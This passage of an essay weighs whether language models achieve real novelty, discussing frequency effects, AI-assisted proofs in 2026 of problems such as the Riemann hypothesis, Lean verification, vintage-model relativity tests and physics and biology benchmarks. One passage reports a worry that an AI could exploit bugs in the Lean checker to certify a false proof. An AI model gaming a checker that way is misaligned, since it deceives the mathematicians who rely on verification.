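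The losses were much larger where a contrast depended on knowledge of a particular word. For example, recognizing that "herself" can refer to a *bhikkhuni* requires knowing that the word means a Buddhist nun, who is a woman. When White and Arase asked six of the models directly whether sentences of this kind were acceptable, accuracy fell by about 18 points, from 90.5%. It fell by 15 points on a contrast that depends on which verbs can be passive, as "readjusted" can and "flounced" can't. Accuracy on subject-verb agreement fell little by comparison, and in some cases rare words improved it. This is again the difference between facts and methods, because the meaning of *bhikkhuni* can't be worked out from the rules of grammar.

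Native speakers also had trouble with the contrasts on which the models got worse. When they felt able to choose, they picked the right sentence 97.7% of the time with common words and 87.7% with very rare ones. They couldn't decide in about a third of the cases with very rare words. Some of the models' decline therefore comes from the sentences themselves. Even very rare words also aren't absent from training, since a word that occurs seven times in every 100 million would appear about 700,000 times in a training text of ten trillion words.

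### What each side can claim

Sceptics can point to clear failures at n = 0. Small models didn't work out how zero behaves, and talkie wrote only trivial Python even when given examples. These results refute the claim that pretraining alone always produces general methods. But all the models in the strictest tests were small or weak, and none had reasoning training. Repeating the tests with a leading model would mean pretraining it from scratch without zero or without computer code. That would be very expensive, and the results with talkie suggest that some of the excluded material would get in anyway.

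For leading models, the evidence therefore comes from tasks that are new as a whole but have many familiar parts. This evidence counts strongly against the claim that models fail at any task with a training frequency of zero. GPT-5 predicted the outputs of random machines much better than chance, and mastered them once it had a description. Sceptics have a stronger case that models often need to be told what kind of problem they are facing, and can be erratic otherwise.

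Proponents can claim that a complete failure may disappear after little practice. A model that could do nothing with the number zero learned to use it fairly well when fewer than 1% of its training problems contained it. However, "a few examples" can mean very different amounts of help. A handful of examples in the prompt did little for talkie, and GPT-5 didn't match a 4-gram rule even when given 29 labelled letters. So rapid recovery after training doesn't imply that a model can learn something new during a conversation.

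Only somebody who already understood zero could have written those 64 problems, and a scientist at the edge of a field has no such person to ask. Reward training could make up for the missing examples only if the model sometimes succeeded without help. Zeng and colleagues can't tell us whether their models would have, because they had each model choose the most probable symbol at every step, and an answer with a probability of 0.4% would almost never come out that way.

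## Whether the mathematical proofs of 2026 count as novelty

A leading model's training text can't contain the solution to an open problem in mathematics, because nobody has written one down. If the problem is famous, generations of mathematicians have also already tried the obvious ways of combining what they know. Between May and November 2026, AI systems solved several of the most famous open problems and solved or advanced hundreds of others. So leading models can succeed when the training frequency of the whole task is zero. It is harder to tell whether they also invented new concepts.

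### From May to November

In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made 80 years earlier. Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and believed that the number grows only slightly faster than n. Nature's *AI cracks 80-year-old mathematics challenge* (2026) reports that the model needed a single prompt from the company's mathematicians. In July, according to Fortune (2026), Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to settle the Jacobian conjecture, a proposed test for whether a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse.

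OpenAI followed in August with solutions to ten major problems. One was to find how many points are needed to guarantee a triangle of a single colour when the line between every pair of points has one of k colours. OpenAI's model proved that this number grows faster than any exponential function of k. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) writes in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that he had not necessarily expected to see this problem solved in his lifetime.

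*After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) recounts that OpenAI announced on 8 September that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each, is whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. They can, because the fluid's speed becomes infinite in a finite time if an outside force pushes it in the right way. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* puts the computing cost at millions of dollars and links to TechSpot's earlier report that 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours, which equals about a century of work for a single agent.

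OpenAI released the 722 papers on 6 October. It had given an internal model about 4,000 problems and sorted the resulting papers into 372 groups. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) describes these groups as results that each solve an open problem or make substantial progress on one. If each result corresponds to one problem, the model succeeded on about 9% of the problems.

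Early in November, the startup Physical Superintelligence used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much faster quantum computers can be on certain problems. On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. On the same day, Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster showed, with heavy use of AI, that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down even without an outside force (Tao, 2026, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). A few days later, Anthropic and OpenAI separately proved that VP and VNP, two classes of computational problem, are different. Leslie Valiant had conjectured this in 1979, and many experts see it as a step towards the P versus NP problem, which is still open (Quanta Magazine, *Transformation*).

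### The Riemann proof and its ancestor

The Riemann hypothesis is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains it by imagining a lottery in which each whole number x has a chance of 1/ln x of being prime, independently of the others. The hypothesis says that the real number of primes up to n differs from the lottery's prediction by at most about √n, the size of an ordinary statistical fluctuation. (The exact bound includes a factor that grows much more slowly.)

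There are about 279 trillion primes up to 10¹⁶, and the square root of 10¹⁶ is 100 million. One of OpenAI's October results had already limited the error to about n^(7/8), which is 100 trillion here. Nobody had previously proved a limit with any exponent below 1, and Aaronson thinks this result already had most of the full hypothesis's implications for number theory.

Alpöge describes his proof as a descendant of an argument that Sergei Stepanov found in 1969 for a simpler version of the hypothesis. This version is about how many solutions an equation such as y² = x³ + 1 has when numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock with q hours, where q is a prime. The number is always within about 2√q of q.

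To prove bounds like this, Stepanov constructed a polynomial that is zero at every relevant value of x, and not just once but M times over, meaning that if a is one of those values, the polynomial is divisible by (x − a)ᴹ. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repetitions, so there can be at most D/M such values. A larger M therefore helps, but it also makes the polynomial's degree larger. Leaving out constants, the error in the final count is at most

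M + q/M

If q is about 10,000, the error with M = 1 could be about 10,000, which is too weak a bound to be useful. The error is at most about 1,010 with M = 10, about 200 with M = 100, and about 1,010 again with M = 1,000. The best choice is M = √q, which gives the bound that the hypothesis requires.

The ordinary whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of being zero M times over. Finding one would be something like differentiating a whole number. Alpöge and Claude instead used theta lifts, an established operation that turns one highly symmetric function into another of a different type. In the proof, each lift serves as one repetition. The benefit grows in proportion to the number of lifts, while one of the drawbacks grows with the square of that number. For a sum over the primes up to X, the right number of lifts is about √X, or about a thousand for the primes up to a million.

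### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of Alpöge's account of the collaboration. Alpöge planned to combine two quite different ideas, one of them new, that appear together in a simplified ("toy") setting. He guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem, and from there, he says, Claude far outpaced him. Claude suggested the chain of √X lifts, which Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians, and he counts tens of similar contributions. He admits that he has little mastery of the type of function the chain uses.

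His timeline runs from 6 October, when he recognised an argument in OpenAI's release as Stepanov's method without the repetitions, to 16 November. So an idea from one company's model helped another company's model prove the Riemann hypothesis within six weeks.

This is one man's account, and he had Claude compile the timeline. He works for Anthropic, so he may be inclined to overstate Claude's contribution. But he had also planned since he was a student to work on this problem, which gave him a strong reason to claim as much of the credit as he honestly could.

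The suggestion of √X looks like recombination, because someone who knows Stepanov's argument and already thinks of each lift as one repetition could guess the length by analogy. Alpöge himself asks what else it could have been. The harder part was to take seriously a chain whose length grows without limit, and then to control every link in it. The announcement doesn't specify which of them first thought of using lifts as repetitions. Alpöge writes only that the ideas in the toy setting "led us" to examine chains of lifts.

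### Seventeen million lines

Alpöge released the proof only in Lean, as about 17 million lines of code. Williams thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026).

Nobody could check such a proof by reading it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers confirmed the proof within about a day. They checked that the hypothesis was stated correctly, that the code compiled and proved exactly that statement, and that several independent programs accepted every step. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms.

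On the day of the announcement, Aaronson had pointed out that past bugs in Lean had allowed proofs of 0 = 1, and that a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit such a bug. He still bet that the proof would stand, because no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed to be retracted, while several without one had. The volunteers also addressed his worry, since two of the programs they used come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, provided standard set theory is sound.

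The length is a poor measure of how much mathematics the argument needs. On 25 November, a team at Anthropic released a version with 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original.

### New mathematics or a new connection

Some mathematicians had expected that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need new ideas on a large scale. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador recalls two remarks by the leading mathematician Terence Tao. In March 2026, Tao expected problems of this kind to require either new mathematics or a new link between fields. In October, five weeks before the proof appeared, he said that AI still couldn't touch the Riemann hypothesis and that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050.

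Tao's October forecast was wrong, but his March remark may have been right. So far, the proof looks like a new connection between existing areas, which is recombination. On the day the proof was released, Tao wrote that, from a very early analysis, it seemed to use the full power of modern work in arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a large network of links between number theory and the study of symmetry. Filippo Nuccio, a number theorist, thought it contained basically everything his field had produced in 50 years.

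Zador tried to measure this breadth. With Claude's help, he mapped five proofs written in Lean, two found with AI (the Riemann proof and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof) and three found by people, including that of Fermat's Last Theorem. He divided mathematics into 35 fields by clustering about 30,000 highly cited papers, and assigned each proof file to a field based on the names of the file and the results in it. The Riemann proof was the broadest by this measure. Its steps covered 12 fields, in a count that gives less weight to fields with few steps, and 29% of the links between steps joined different fields.

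The map fits what mathematicians have told Zador about AI proofs, but it is weak evidence. He warns that he isn't a mathematician and that software generated all of it. Two of the five proofs, including the one for Navier–Stokes, were classified even more roughly than the others. The original Riemann code also contained a lot of material that the shorter version omits, so its spread across fields may partly reflect how Claude wrote it. More importantly, the method can't detect a new concept. If the proof contained a definition that no mathematician had ever used, the software would have put it into one of the 35 existing fields.

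The fluid results are easier to classify, because mathematicians understand them better. In a post of 8 September, Tao (2026) explained that Alpöge and Buckmaster had extended an approach by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. It builds a solution by adding small, rapid ripples to a slower flow. The flow amplifies the ripples until they dominate, and then the process repeats. Earlier work had succeeded only with a somewhat rough outside force, while the new work used a smooth one for several equations. Tao says that the November proof, which uses no outside force, also follows one of the expected approaches. A computer first finds an approximate solution that breaks down, and a rigorous argument then shows that an exact solution exists close to it. These are major results, but mathematicians had already outlined the approaches behind them.

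Within hours of each other, two companies proved that VP and VNP are different. This also suggests that the necessary ideas were already available, as they were when Darwin and Wallace each arrived at natural selection. The timing is weaker evidence here, because the companies were competing for the same prizes and one may have hurried to publish when it saw the other's proof.

The mathematicians who checked the Riemann proof saw new ideas in it. The Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to explanations of "the new ideas in this proof", and Alpöge calls the ideas in his toy setting new. But good mathematics often contains new ideas, and most of them are not new concepts in Zahavy's sense, which requires something on the scale of the equivalence principle.

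It is also difficult to say that a theorem needs a new concept, because one proof may need the concept while another does not. In the 1940s, for example, André Weil proved a more general result than Stepanov's theorem, and rebuilt the foundations of algebraic geometry to do so. Stepanov later reached many of the same conclusions with little more than polynomials. His theorem therefore did not require conceptual invention, though after Weil's proof it would have been natural to think that it did. Perhaps mathematicians made the same mistake about the Riemann hypothesis.

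A fairer test of conceptual invention would be whether other mathematicians use ideas from the Riemann proof in their own work once they understand it. When mathematicians invent an important concept, others apply it to problems its inventor never considered. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Thorne, a number theorist at Cambridge, spoke about the proof to hundreds of mathematicians on 1 December. So this process has started, but two weeks is far too short to judge.

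### Are models only good at counterexamples?

Gowers noticed in August that nearly all of the most famous problems that models had solved, including the Erdős and Jacobian conjectures, were solved with a counterexample. If this pattern held generally, the results would be weaker evidence of novelty, since one can sometimes find a counterexample by searching through many candidates without developing any theory.

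He was careful not to rely on this pattern, because models had also proved difficult positive statements and it isn't always clear what counts as a counterexample. For example, Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. A logician could restate this as the discovery of a number N with the unusual property that every odd number above it is the sum of three primes. But Vinogradov wasn't looking for such a number, and nobody would call his theorem a counterexample.

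The results since August suggest that models are good at more than finding counterexamples. The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that infinitely many points (the non-trivial zeros of a certain function) all lie on one line, and no single example could prove that. The VP and VNP proofs show that no efficient method of a certain kind exists for a particular calculation, which also requires ruling out infinitely many possibilities.

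Gowers also doubted that models were better than everyone at every aspect of mathematics, because models that good and that fast would have produced much more of a flood of results. Eight weeks later, OpenAI released 372 results at once, which is a flood by any ordinary standard, though the model apparently made no publishable progress on about nine tenths of the problems it received. OpenAI released summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, so outsiders have little evidence of how it found the rest or why it failed on other problems.

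### Marcus on human guidance

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, published two days after the announcement, Marcus (2026) called the result truly amazing but widely misinterpreted. He thinks current AI couldn't have proved the hypothesis alone. Alpöge is an exceptionally talented mathematician who knows a lot about AI, and he guided Claude throughout.

By Alpöge's own account, that is right about this proof. He chose the problem, noticed that an argument in someone else's release was relevant, and decided which ideas to combine. So he did much of the work of seeing which parts belong together, which sceptics say models can't do. No one has repeated the work without him, so we can't tell whether Claude would have found the same approach.

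However, the point about guidance does not hold for AI work on open problems in general. The Erdős result took one prompt. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the October results also came from a single prompt to a single agent. People still chose the 4,000 problems, and choosing a good problem is a large part of research. But when the model solved a problem, it usually found the solution without human guidance.

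Marcus also stresses that Alpöge and Claude relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of checked mathematics that hundreds of people or more had built over years. A simple calculation supports him. If a model got each line of a proof right 99.9999% of the time, independently of the others, its chance of writing 17 million lines without a mistake would be about one in 24 million. It would have almost no chance of getting a proof of that length right without a checker to catch its errors, and few other fields have anything like Lean.

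Mathlib didn't contain the argument, though, and the original proof was about eight times as long as the whole library. A sceptic who attributes the success to Lean still accepts that a model with a checker can solve a problem nobody had solved before, which contradicts the argument for a ceiling.

Marcus had not heard of any new technique or concept in the proof. He compares it to IBM's computer Deep Blue beating the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by what he calls brute force, an achievement that did not generalise to much else. Zador makes the same comparison and describes a proof as a path through a vast tree of possible arguments.

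The comparison with Deep Blue is only partly right. Deep Blue could examine an enormous number of positions because chess has only about 30 legal moves at each turn. A proof allows far more options at each step, so nobody can get far by trying them all. In the example of 10,000 known techniques, there were already too many chains of six to try. Claude must have made good guesses about which steps to try. OpenAI's 10,000 agents look more like brute force, but the average October result used only a fraction of that project's computing power.

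The mathematician Kit Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, prefers a comparison with Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Expert commentators at first took the move for a mistake. The √X chain fits this comparison fairly well, since it surprised an expert and seemed natural afterwards. AlphaGo had found a good move that people had learned not to consider, and had not invented a new concept either.

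### Understanding and correctness

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede raise a different objection, that nobody understands the argument. They are not claiming that it is wrong, though the quotation marks around "proof" could suggest that. For most of history, they argue, mathematicians could prove a theorem only if they grasped the ideas that make it true, and they could pass those ideas on to others. A proof also gave each reader a reason to believe the theorem without trusting anyone else. Millions of lines of code may establish that the theorem is true, but they don't convey the ideas behind it or give readers a reason to believe it without trusting anyone else.

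Many mathematicians share this concern. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) describes a common view in the profession that proofs were always a proxy for the real goal, human understanding, and lose their value as a proxy once machines can produce them without it. Fortune quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who says that understanding something means making it fit in your brain so well that you could regenerate it from the idea. In a post of 3 September, Tao (2026) warned that a mostly AI-generated solution of Navier–Stokes could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. He thought the answer itself would make little difference to weather forecasting, for example, so most of the benefit would have come from what mathematicians learned while working on it.

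None of this supports the argument that models can't solve new problems. A correct proof of an open theorem is a new result whether or not anyone understands it, and defining proof to require human insight only changes what the achievement is called. The objection does matter to whether the proof contains new concepts, because no one can say with confidence what kind of ideas a proof contains before they understand it. Marcus says that he has heard of no new concepts, and Zador says the proof needed no new kind of mathematics as far as anyone can yet tell, but both comments reflect only the first days of reading.

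The lack of understanding may also be temporary. Besides the 76,000-line version, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had written an outline of the shorter proof and a guide to the longer one by 28 November. Aaronson expected mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves. They still may, but they now have much better material to work from than on the first day.

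### Which sceptical claims survive

The proofs refute the claim that language models must fail on problems nobody has solved. They also refute weaker versions of it, such as the view that models can solve only new problems that are minor or happen to suit them. That suspicion was reasonable while AI companies could choose which successes to announce. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that the Riemann hypothesis is different because people had named it in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of very advanced AI. Forecasters had expected it to remain unsolved for years longer.

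Howard's view that models are good at combining what they remember has held up well. Such combinations can evidently achieve much more than most experts thought, so the claim that a model can "only" recombine is no longer grounds for reassurance or dismissal. If recombination is enough for the Riemann hypothesis, it may be enough for a large part of research.

The proofs are compatible with frequency effects. Solving one open problem in eleven shows that a model can succeed at a training frequency of zero, but not that it can do so reliably, and the same model might still do worse on a rare cipher than on a common one. The proofs also do not show that a model can choose an important question for itself, since people posed every problem in the sequence, most of them decades ago.

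The proofs don't refute Zahavy's claim either, partly because he restricted it to the physical sciences. Mathematicians haven't yet identified a concept in any of them that is as new as the equivalence principle was in 1907. The Riemann proof is the best place to look for one, but they have had only two weeks to study it.

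## Whether success carries over to science and work that is hard to check

Volunteers used Lean to confirm a proof of 17 million lines in about a day. Most of science has no comparable way to check results. A biologist may wait weeks for an experiment that only partly answers the question, and physicists may need decades to find out whether a theory describes nature. If language models succeed in mathematics mainly because results there are easy to check, we can't infer much from their proofs about how well they will do in other fields.

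A frequency effect matters less when a model can make many attempts, but how much less depends on how long each attempt takes to check. Suppose that unfamiliarity cuts a model's chance of success per attempt from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. The table compares a computer that checks one attempt per second with a laboratory that runs 100 experiments a month, assuming that attempts are independent and checks are always right.

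| Chance of success per attempt | Attempts for a 50% chance of at least one success | Time on the computer | Time in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 7 | 7 seconds | 2 days |
| 1 in 100 | 69 | about a minute | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 6,900 | about 2 hours | almost 6 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 690,000 | 8 days | almost 580 years |

The drop from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 adds about two hours on the computer and almost six years in the laboratory. The sceptics' argument should therefore be strongest where checking is slow, because a model there has to succeed within its first few guesses.

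### The Einstein test

In February 2026, at a summit in New Delhi, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a test of scientific invention that he thinks could serve as a test of general AI. Developers would train a language model only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The test is appealing because scientific invention is usually very hard to check, but physicists already know this theory and have confirmed it, so they could easily check the model's answer.

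Hassabis's 1911 cutoff makes the test easier than it looks. Einstein had already published the equivalence principle, and in 1911 he used it to predict how much the Sun's gravity bends starlight. In Zahavy's account, this principle was the jump that language models can't make, but with Hassabis's cutoff it would already be in the training text. The model would still have to work out that gravity is the curvature of space and time, and then find the equations. A 1906 cutoff, before Einstein published the principle, would be a better test of Zahavy's claim.

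The closest attempt so far is by Michael Hla, an independent AI researcher. Zhang Jiaxin (张佳欣, 2026) describes it in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an article in China's Science and Technology Daily that draws on reporting by Nature. Hla trained a model, Machina Mirabilis, only on text from before 1900, hoping it would produce quantum mechanics, special relativity and general relativity. He gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a physicist in a lift and observations that physicists of the time could have made, such as the photoelectric effect.

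In the photoelectric effect, light knocks electrons out of a metal. Brighter light releases more electrons but doesn't make them faster. Einstein explained this in 1905 by assuming that light comes in separate quanta, each with an energy proportional to the light's frequency ν. The fastest electrons then leave with the energy

K = hν − W

where h is Planck's constant and W is the energy an electron needs to escape. For sodium, W is about 2.3 electronvolts, a unit suited to single atoms. A quantum of red light carries about 1.8 electronvolts, so red light releases no electrons however bright it is. A quantum of violet light carries about 3.1, which leaves the electron with 0.8.

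One answer from Hla's model was that the light breaks up into many independent pulses. This is close to the idea of quanta, but it lacks the link between energy and frequency, which is needed to explain why red light fails to eject electrons. The answer may not have been very original. Newton had described light as a stream of particles, and in the 1890s George Stokes explained X-rays as irregular pulses, so both ideas could have been in the model's training data.

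Usually the model failed altogether. It wrote plausible physics in the style of its period but didn't connect the observations with one another.

This is weak evidence about large models. Even talkie, the large vintage model that Levine and colleagues trained, learned from less than 2% as much text as Meta's Llama 3, a model from 2024. Hla's hints included the lift experiment, which leads to the equivalence principle, but his model still made no progress, so it was probably poor at ordinary physics as well as lacking Einstein's insight. Testers could check for this by first giving a vintage model physics exam questions from 1900, since there is little point in asking for relativity from a model that can't answer them.

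A rough calculation shows that a small model's failure is weak evidence. Suppose someone thinks it 50% likely that the largest language models could invent a theory like general relativity. Suppose also that if they can, a small vintage model would pass the test 1% of the time and a very large one 30% of the time, and that if they can't, neither would ever pass. A failure by the small model would lower the 50% to 49.7%. A failure by the very large one would lower it to 41%, which still leaves the question open, since nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed too. A pass would be much stronger evidence, provided that nothing from after the cutoff had leaked into the training text.

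There may be too little text from before 1911 to train a very large model for the test. Reasoning training could make up for part of the shortage, since developers can generate any number of practice problems that use only physics known by then.

### Predicting orbits without a law of gravity

Simulated data is another way around the shortage of old text. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a model that learns to predict planets' positions also learns why planets move as they do. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse, which was enough to predict where it would be. Nearly 80 years later, Newton explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applied to much else.

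The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a 109-million-parameter model to predict each planet's next position. The model became extremely accurate, even on solar systems that were not in its training data. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from guessing that the planet would not move.

They then trained the model a little further to predict the force on each planet. According to Newton, this is

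F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. If the model had been using this law all along, it should have needed only a few examples. But its predictions were poor. The researchers searched for the formula that best fit the predicted forces in each of five samples of solar systems, and found five different formulas, all wrong. In one sample, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), so distance made no difference.

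The test was fairly generous. A planet's orbit doesn't reveal the planet's own mass, because gravity accelerates all objects equally whatever their mass. The researchers therefore gave the model the force at two moments in each test system, so it only had to work out the effect of distance. A very simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law in all five samples.

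Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces, and asked for the rest. Most of the answers were poor, although all three models can recite Newton's law of gravitation. The masses don't change within one solar system, so the models could have found the rest by noticing that the number times the square of the planet's distance from the sun is always the same. This resembles GPT-5's difficulty with the random machines, which it mastered once it had a description of them, but Vafa and colleagues didn't test whether a hint would have helped.

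The first model failed partly because of how its position data was encoded. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own unrelated symbol. The model had to learn which intervals were neighbours, and did so only roughly. Without reliable distances, it could hardly compute a force that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added small random errors during training so that their model learned to recover from its own mistakes.

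What their model then learned depended on how far back it could look. With the last 100 positions, it represented the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. With only the last two, it represented the force almost perfectly. Two positions are enough in Newton's physics because, over a short time Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + a × (Δt)²

where a is the acceleration that the force produces. A model with so little of the curve to continue does better by working out the force.

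But the model that could look back further made better predictions, so training for accuracy alone would favour Kepler's ellipses. Liu and colleagues chose the limit of two because they already knew Newton's law. This supports Zahavy's point that once a learner's errors are very small, training does little to push it towards a deeper theory. A language model might still find one if somebody asked it why the orbits are ellipses, which is a different task from predicting the next position.

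Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT who worked on the original orbit study, is more impressed by AI's mathematics. Zhang Jiaxin reports that Mullainathan considers the disproof of Erdős's conjecture a genuine conceptual advance, because the model introduced some small new abstractions and did not just search by brute force, though it still relied on ideas in the existing literature. If he is right, conceptual invention is a matter of degree, and models have already made some small inventions. He also suggests judging AI scientists by how simple their theories are, how much they explain and how well they predict. A model that needs a different law of gravity for every sample would do badly on the first two standards, even if its predictions were accurate.

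### Fifty calculations in theoretical physics

Physicists can often check a calculation even when they don't know whether the theory behind it is true. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) uses this to test AI agents on 50 unpublished problems from specialists in areas ranging from fluid flow to cosmology. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less. In one problem, the solver must calculate the Page time, a quantity from the study of how information escapes from black holes, in a four-dimensional model. An earlier paper did a similar calculation in five dimensions. The solver has to find that paper, adapt its equations and write a program that can handle the points where they break down, which took one of that paper's authors about a day.

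With web access and programming tools, GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right, at an average cost of $2.33, and Claude Opus 5.5 got 46. Without web access, both got 46. Each agent had only one run, and 49 out of 50 is compatible with a true success rate from about 89% to almost 100%. The researchers had at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but the experts rechecked and found subtle errors in their own solutions. All of those answers from Astra were correct.

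As far as the researchers know, none of the answers was public, so this is another success on problems whose solutions had a training frequency of zero. But the problems were only mildly novel. Contributors often made one by changing the conditions in one of their recent papers, and Chandra and colleagues call the result "turn-the-crank" research, which needs no great originality. They also think the agents have memorised much of the physics literature, since most agents did almost as well without web access.

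Several of the mistakes resemble GPT-4's cipher errors, because the models replaced the calculation in the question with a published one. On the Page time problem, Gemini 3.8 Flash and the open model GLM 5.3 used the five-dimensional formulas without adapting them. On another problem, Opus 5.5 took its starting data from a related paper, although the question specified different data. It did not make this mistake without web access, so the likely cause was the paper it had just read, not its training text.

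Astra failed only one problem, which no other agent solved either. The task was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, which is a form of abduction. But one problem is very little evidence for Zahavy's claim, and this one also depends on a loose reading of some terms in the question.

A correct final number also doesn't guarantee a sound argument, a point *PHYRD* (2026) makes about theoretical physics in general. It contains 63 problems on deriving published results and 43 on what happens when the theoretical conditions change. The remaining failures included missing arguments, mistakes about the structure of a theory, and bad algebra.

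By October 2026, agents had solved famous problems in mathematics but had made no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics on their own. Chandra and colleagues think the reason is the work that comes before a calculation. Physicists have to build a theory, find a good question about it and turn that question into something they can calculate. If the problem proves too hard, a good researcher finds an easier one that is equally interesting. In Chandra and colleagues' experience, agents are not good at this, and when asked to suggest new problems, they focus on details that people may find dull. The researchers admit that they can't quantify these impressions and that others may have had different experiences.

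The same weakness may not have shown in mathematics, because people had already posed the problems that agents solved. The major open questions in physics, such as what dark matter is, are rarely precise statements to prove, and physicists can't answer many of them without new observations.

### Hypotheses that need an experiment

In biology, one experiment seldom settles anything. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate solution costs almost nothing, with biomedicine, where every test is slow, costly and only partly informative. Suppose that 1 in 100 of a model's hypotheses is true, and that an experiment supports 80% of true hypotheses and 5% of false ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a hypothesis is true after one successful experiment is

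(0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 14%

A second independent success raises the probability that the hypothesis is true to 72%, and a third to 98%. If 1 in 10 of the model's hypotheses were true, a single success would already give 64%, so better guesses save a lot of laboratory time. Slow experiments also make it harder to train a model to guess better, because each reward may take weeks or months to arrive and may be wrong.

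Even so, Zitnik says that laboratories have confirmed findings from several AI systems. Fewer systems complete the whole cycle of proposing a hypothesis, testing it and revising it. A group at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden has built a laboratory that does this with brewer's yeast. According to *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026), the group added language models and automated reasoning to Eve, a robot designed for drug discovery. The system identifies biological questions, recommends experiments and evaluates the results. The university reports that the system has made new discoveries and validated them with minimal human intervention.

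This is direct evidence against the view that models can contribute only where a computer can check the answer. But yeast is a favourable case, because it multiplies within hours, is cheap to grow, and biologists know a great deal about it. A hypothesis about human ageing could take years to test, and a robot can't do much to shorten that.

A more famous result from September 2026 is harder to assess. Researchers at Anthropic prompted about 950 agents to search a large DNA database, and the agents found an unknown enzyme system that resembles CRISPR. CRISPR is a bacterial defence that cuts up the DNA of viruses, and biologists have adapted it to edit genes. Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, calls it a major advance that the AI made the discovery mostly on its own, but adds that the company's experts don't know what the system does. Hunt (2026) reports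 in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that the announcement soon became controversial.

The history of CRISPR suggests how much work may remain. Researchers in Japan noticed its unusual repeated sequences in 1987, but it took 20 more years for an experiment to show that bacteria use them against viruses. Finding a pattern in a database is close to a checkable task, because other people can look up the same sequences. It takes much longer to learn what the pattern does, and no one has yet done this for Anthropic's system.

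MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026) reports another objection to the word "discovery". Critics complain that AI companies present their systems as discoverers rather than as instruments like the microscope, and argue that new knowledge comes from collaboration and a growing collection of tools. This dispute is mostly about credit. How much people still had to do matters more for forecasts, and here they at least set the agents their task.

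### Is the gap growing?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's abilities. There are good reasons to think this gap in performance exists. AI agents have proved famous conjectures and done physics calculations almost perfectly, yet physicists still find them poor at choosing problems. Reasoning training also works best where software can check the result, so checkable tasks should improve first.

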